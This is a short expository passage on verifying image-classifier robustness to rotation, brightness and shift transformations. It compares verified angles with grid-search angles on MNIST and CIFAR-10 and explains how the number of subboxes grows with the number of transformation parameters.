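Reaching 46.24 degrees takes about 93 explicit intervals, or roughly 9,300 parts of 0.005 degrees each. Each query checks only one randomly chosen wrong label, so these angles are larger than a full robustness query would give.

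All five networks are tested with the same one-parameter query, so the number of free inputs can't explain why the verified angle is about 90% of the grid-search angle on MNIST but less than 40% on CIFAR-10. The grid search may have missed smaller misclassified angles on CIFAR-10, but the bounds are probably also looser there. In the earlier count N^n, one parameter fixes n at 1, but N still depends on how sharply the whole computation can change, including the map from angle to pixels. The single-input networks of Bournez and colleagues show how large N can become in the worst case.

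Some changes can be verified without computing bounds. An image can shift by only a limited number of whole pixels, so Mohapatra and colleagues ran the network on every shifted image. They did the same for square patches covering part of the picture. The average running time was below 1.4 seconds for both. But angles and brightness levels are continuous, so checking a grid of values could miss a counterexample between them.

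Combining several kinds of change brings the exponent back. With 100 parts per parameter, two parameters require 10,000 subboxes and five require 10 billion.
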